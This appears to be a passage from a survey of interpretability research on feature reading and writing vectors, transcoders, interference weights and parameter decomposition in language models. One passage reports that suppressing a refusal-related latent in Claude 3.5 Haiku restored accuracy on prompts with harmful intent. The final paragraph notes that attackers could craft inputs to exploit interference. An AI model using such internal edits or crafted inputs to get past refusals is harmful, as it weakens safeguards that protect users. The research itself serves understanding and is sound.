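The inner product of b_cat with a_cat is 1, and its inner product with a_happy is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Reading along a_cat instead would add 0.6 to the cat reading of every happy text.

Interventions require the writing vector a_cat, because adding it to the activation h raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding the reading vector b_cat raises the cat reading by 1.56 but also lowers the happy reading by 0.94. Removing the cat feature requires both vectors, because the correct edit subtracts (b_cat · h) a_cat, which is zero for a happy text without cats. The common method of removing the component along a_cat would change that text's cat reading from 0 to −0.6.

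A feature's reading and writing vectors can differ much more than this. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which the two are nearly perpendicular for every feature, while all the writing vectors point in nearly the same direction. They do this by adding one large shared vector to all the writing vectors and a second to all the reading vectors. Such codes need long vectors. If all the vectors have length at most γ, the cosine similarity between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ², so the two must point in nearly the same direction when γ is close to 1 and the error ε is small.

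In an SAE, the encoder weights estimate reading vectors and the decoder columns estimate writing vectors. Garg and colleagues note that people have been unsure which of these is a feature's true direction. A good estimate of one doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the other. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 known features, each of which closely matched a decoder column. In a well-trained SAE, two of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 17 never did.

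Collisions also depend on both vectors. Feature j adds an error of b_i · a_j times the strength of j to the reading of feature i, so the overlap between a_i and a_j can be a misleading measure of that error. The b_i that matters for behavior is the one in the network's weights, which may differ from the one an observer fits to examples.

### Six levels of claims

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The examples of evidence at each level all come from studies that the survey describes.

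1. The feature is present, meaning that some decoder predicts it from the activations better than a guess made without them. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and simple supervised methods such as linear probes did best.
2. A given type of decoder can read the feature to a stated accuracy. In the chess model of Karvonen and colleagues, linear probes scored 0.98 on properties of the board. Latents from the best SAEs scored 0.48 on the same measure.
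3. The method has identified the feature's direction. The TopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues did this on synthetic data with equally common features. No study can show this for a language model until someone knows its true directions.
4. The recovered features can stand in for the original activations without changing the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for parts of an 18-layer language model that matches its output exactly on a given prompt, although the match depends on correction terms for whatever the features miss.
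5. Changing the feature changes behavior in the way the explanation says it should. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% after researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised this to 93%. The researchers did not test broadly for side effects.
6. The account is faithful to the mechanism, so it predicts the results of interventions that played no part in constructing it.

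Evidence for one level doesn't always imply the levels below it. For example, steering can work with a direction that is only roughly right.

The code-transplant experiment on a small network comes close to the sixth level, because the proposed code correctly predicted which output would become largest. The evidence in language models is much weaker. A 2026 Anthropic update that Shi and colleagues review used groups of three to five latents that responded to similar text, only one of which steered a given prompt. Another language model ranked the latents in each group to try to identify the correct one. When the ranking model was given only the text that activated each latent, the correct latent's average rank was 0.46 (0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). This improved to 0.38 when the model was also given the later latents that each one connects to. Knowing how a feature is used therefore helps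 predict its effects, but most of the error remains.

### Finding what later layers read

A transcoder looks for queries as well as contents. It is trained to reproduce the output of a neuron layer from its input, using a wide set of latents that are rarely active. Each latent has an encoder vector u, which reads the input, and a decoder vector D, which writes to the output. If latent i has strength z_i, its direct contribution to latent j in a later layer is

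z_i (D_i · u_j)

Only z_i depends on the text. The inner product D_i · u_j, called a virtual weight, is computed from the weights alone, so it describes the same connection on every input. It has the same form as b_j · a_i, with transcoder vectors in place of the true ones.

These connections belong to the transcoder, so they describe the original model only as well as the transcoder imitates it. Ameisen and colleagues used latents that read at one layer and write to several. In their graphs, 61% of the influence from input to output passed entirely through latents, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents. The rest passed through correction terms that nobody has interpreted. Their method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Researchers who applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that it gave satisfying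 insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Connections that come from overlap

Even perfectly recovered features would have misleading virtual weights. If the pentagon network only has to copy each feature to its own output, the connection between features 1 and 2 should be zero, but its virtual weight is 0.31 because their directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They give two possible definitions in this informal note, which they ask readers to treat with low confidence. One compares the virtual weights with those of a larger network that has room for every feature. The other removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in loss.

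In the first toy network, which copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, the real connections are mostly larger than the interference weights. In the second, 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the network must apply a more complicated set of connections. Real and interference weights then overlap in size, so discarding the small weights doesn't separate the two kinds. Comparing two training runs is more informative. In the copying network, the real connections are strong in both runs, while the interference weights in one run are unrelated to those in the other.

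*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model correctly predicts "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN", but the largest direct virtual weight from the last token, "IN", favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

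They scored the virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but effectiveness was more informative. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01.

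However, this still left about 100 million weights, or 30% of the model's roughly 331 million virtual weights. Keeping 90% of the total measured helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4%, or about 8 million weights, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that describing the model with different features would give a sparser result. In this view, features are chosen partly to make the connections between them simple, and activations alone may not be enough to determine which features do that.

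### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. The first such method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looks for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed at a time. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a second version made the approach more practical by using smaller components and learning to predict which ones are needed for each input.

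Each piece is a rank-one matrix, UVᵀ, that computes the inner product V · h as a query on the activation vector h and writes the result along U. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, 205 were needed at each position in the text. They expect that, because of superposition, many more may respond to the activations without affecting the output, so they record separately how strongly a piece responds and whether the output depends on it.

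A piece counts as unneeded only if it can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unneeded pieces, without changing the output. Removing them all at once is too weak a test, because two pieces that push the output in opposite directions could both look unneeded, even though removing only one would change the output. There are too many combinations to check, so training uses random ones and others chosen to change the output as much as possible.

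The decomposition passes only part of this test. Random removals raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the needed pieces gave a loss of at least 2.94. When an optimizer searched for the most harmful removals for 20 steps, the output distribution's divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25, so removing supposedly unneeded pieces could still destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable.

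They also found that VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective. A more distinctive result, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the number of VPD parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in a series of runs that varied the number available eightfold, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the number available.

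Olah and colleagues doubt that weights always divide into a sum of mechanisms. If two features point in opposite directions and a layer must double both, a single weight can double both. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when V · h was positive and the other when it was negative. They penalized frequently used pieces to encourage the two computations to separate. Nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference in a network where both are known.

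Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the parts that process chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the parts of a four-layer model that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the published decomposition of the whole model. In a 12-layer model, they removed or redirected memorized sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. This is good evidence that the model uses the parts they found, at least for those sequences.

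### Experiments that the sketch view suggests

If a network queries a sketch, we should be able to calculate how interference affects its behavior from its reading and writing vectors. Three experiments could test this in a language model if we have estimates of those vectors.

The simplest test is to increase the number of active features. It requires a feature i that is absent from a text and whose presence is known to change the answer. In 1,024 dimensions, an unrelated feature typically raises or lowers the reading of i by about 0.03. Adding 16 unrelated features that all raise the reading would shift it by about 0.5, enough to reach a threshold halfway between absent and present. Adding 16 others, half of which raise it and half of which lower it, would leave it about the same. Both edits add the same number of features and lengthen the activation vector by nearly the same amount, so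 if only the first changes the answer, interference is the likely cause. If neither does, the model may be correcting the error, or the estimated reading vector may not be the one it uses.

Swapping codes tests whether later layers identify a feature by its direction. If they do, replacing f_i a_i with f_i a_j should make the model behave as if feature j were present instead of i. Anthropic has run a related test on Claude with J-lens directions. Shi and colleagues report that the sparse combination of these directions that best matched a concept's vector accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Exchanging this small part for that of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was exchanged instead.

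That result shows that the network uses these directions, but a network without superposition could behave the same way. The sketch view also predicts that, after the swap, the feature readings that a_i disturbed will become more accurate and those that a_j disturbs will become less accurate. An experimenter could compute both groups from the code before making the swap.

The most demanding experiment would predict particular collisions from the weights. Researchers would calculate b_i · a_j for many pairs of features and publish the pairs they expect the model to confuse. For comparison, they would include pairs with equally similar meanings but little overlap between b_i and a_j. They would then test inputs that contain feature j but not feature i.

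Repeating this on a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, would help rule out confusions that come from the data. Feature pairs that collide in only one model should cause errors only in that model. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that a network's own overlaps predicted its errors barely better than other networks' overlaps did. But they measured overlaps between activation vectors, which can differ from the overlaps between what one feature writes and what another feature's readers pick up.

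### When a list of features may be enough

Interference plausibly matters little in practice. With 16 active features in 4,096 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of 0.06, so a threshold of 0.5 is eight standard deviations away, and errors would be extremely rare even among a million features. If each layer also removes this small interference before the next layer computes, it never accumulates. An explanation could then list the active features and the rules that connect them, much as programmers describe a computer using bits without mentioning voltages.

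Some evidence fits this picture. Small changes to a model's activations often have little effect on its output, although Hänni and colleagues call this only weak evidence of error correction. Nearly all of the most effective connections in the one-layer transformer were helpful. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can quite likely ignore interference weights, but they caution that this claim needs serious scrutiny.

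Feature-level edits can also work well. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) on a classifier trained to identify people's professions from data in which gender always predicted profession. A person inspected the 67 latents in Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier's output and removed 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%. Removing 55 random latents instead left it at 24%.

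The argument depends on how many features are active and how well the model corrects errors, and nobody has reliably measured either in a large model. With 100 active features in the same 4,096 dimensions, a layer that uses 10,000 of a million features would get about seven false readings, which it might tolerate or correct. But an attacker could choose inputs whose interference adds up, so an account that is accurate on ordinary text might fail on the inputs that matter for security.
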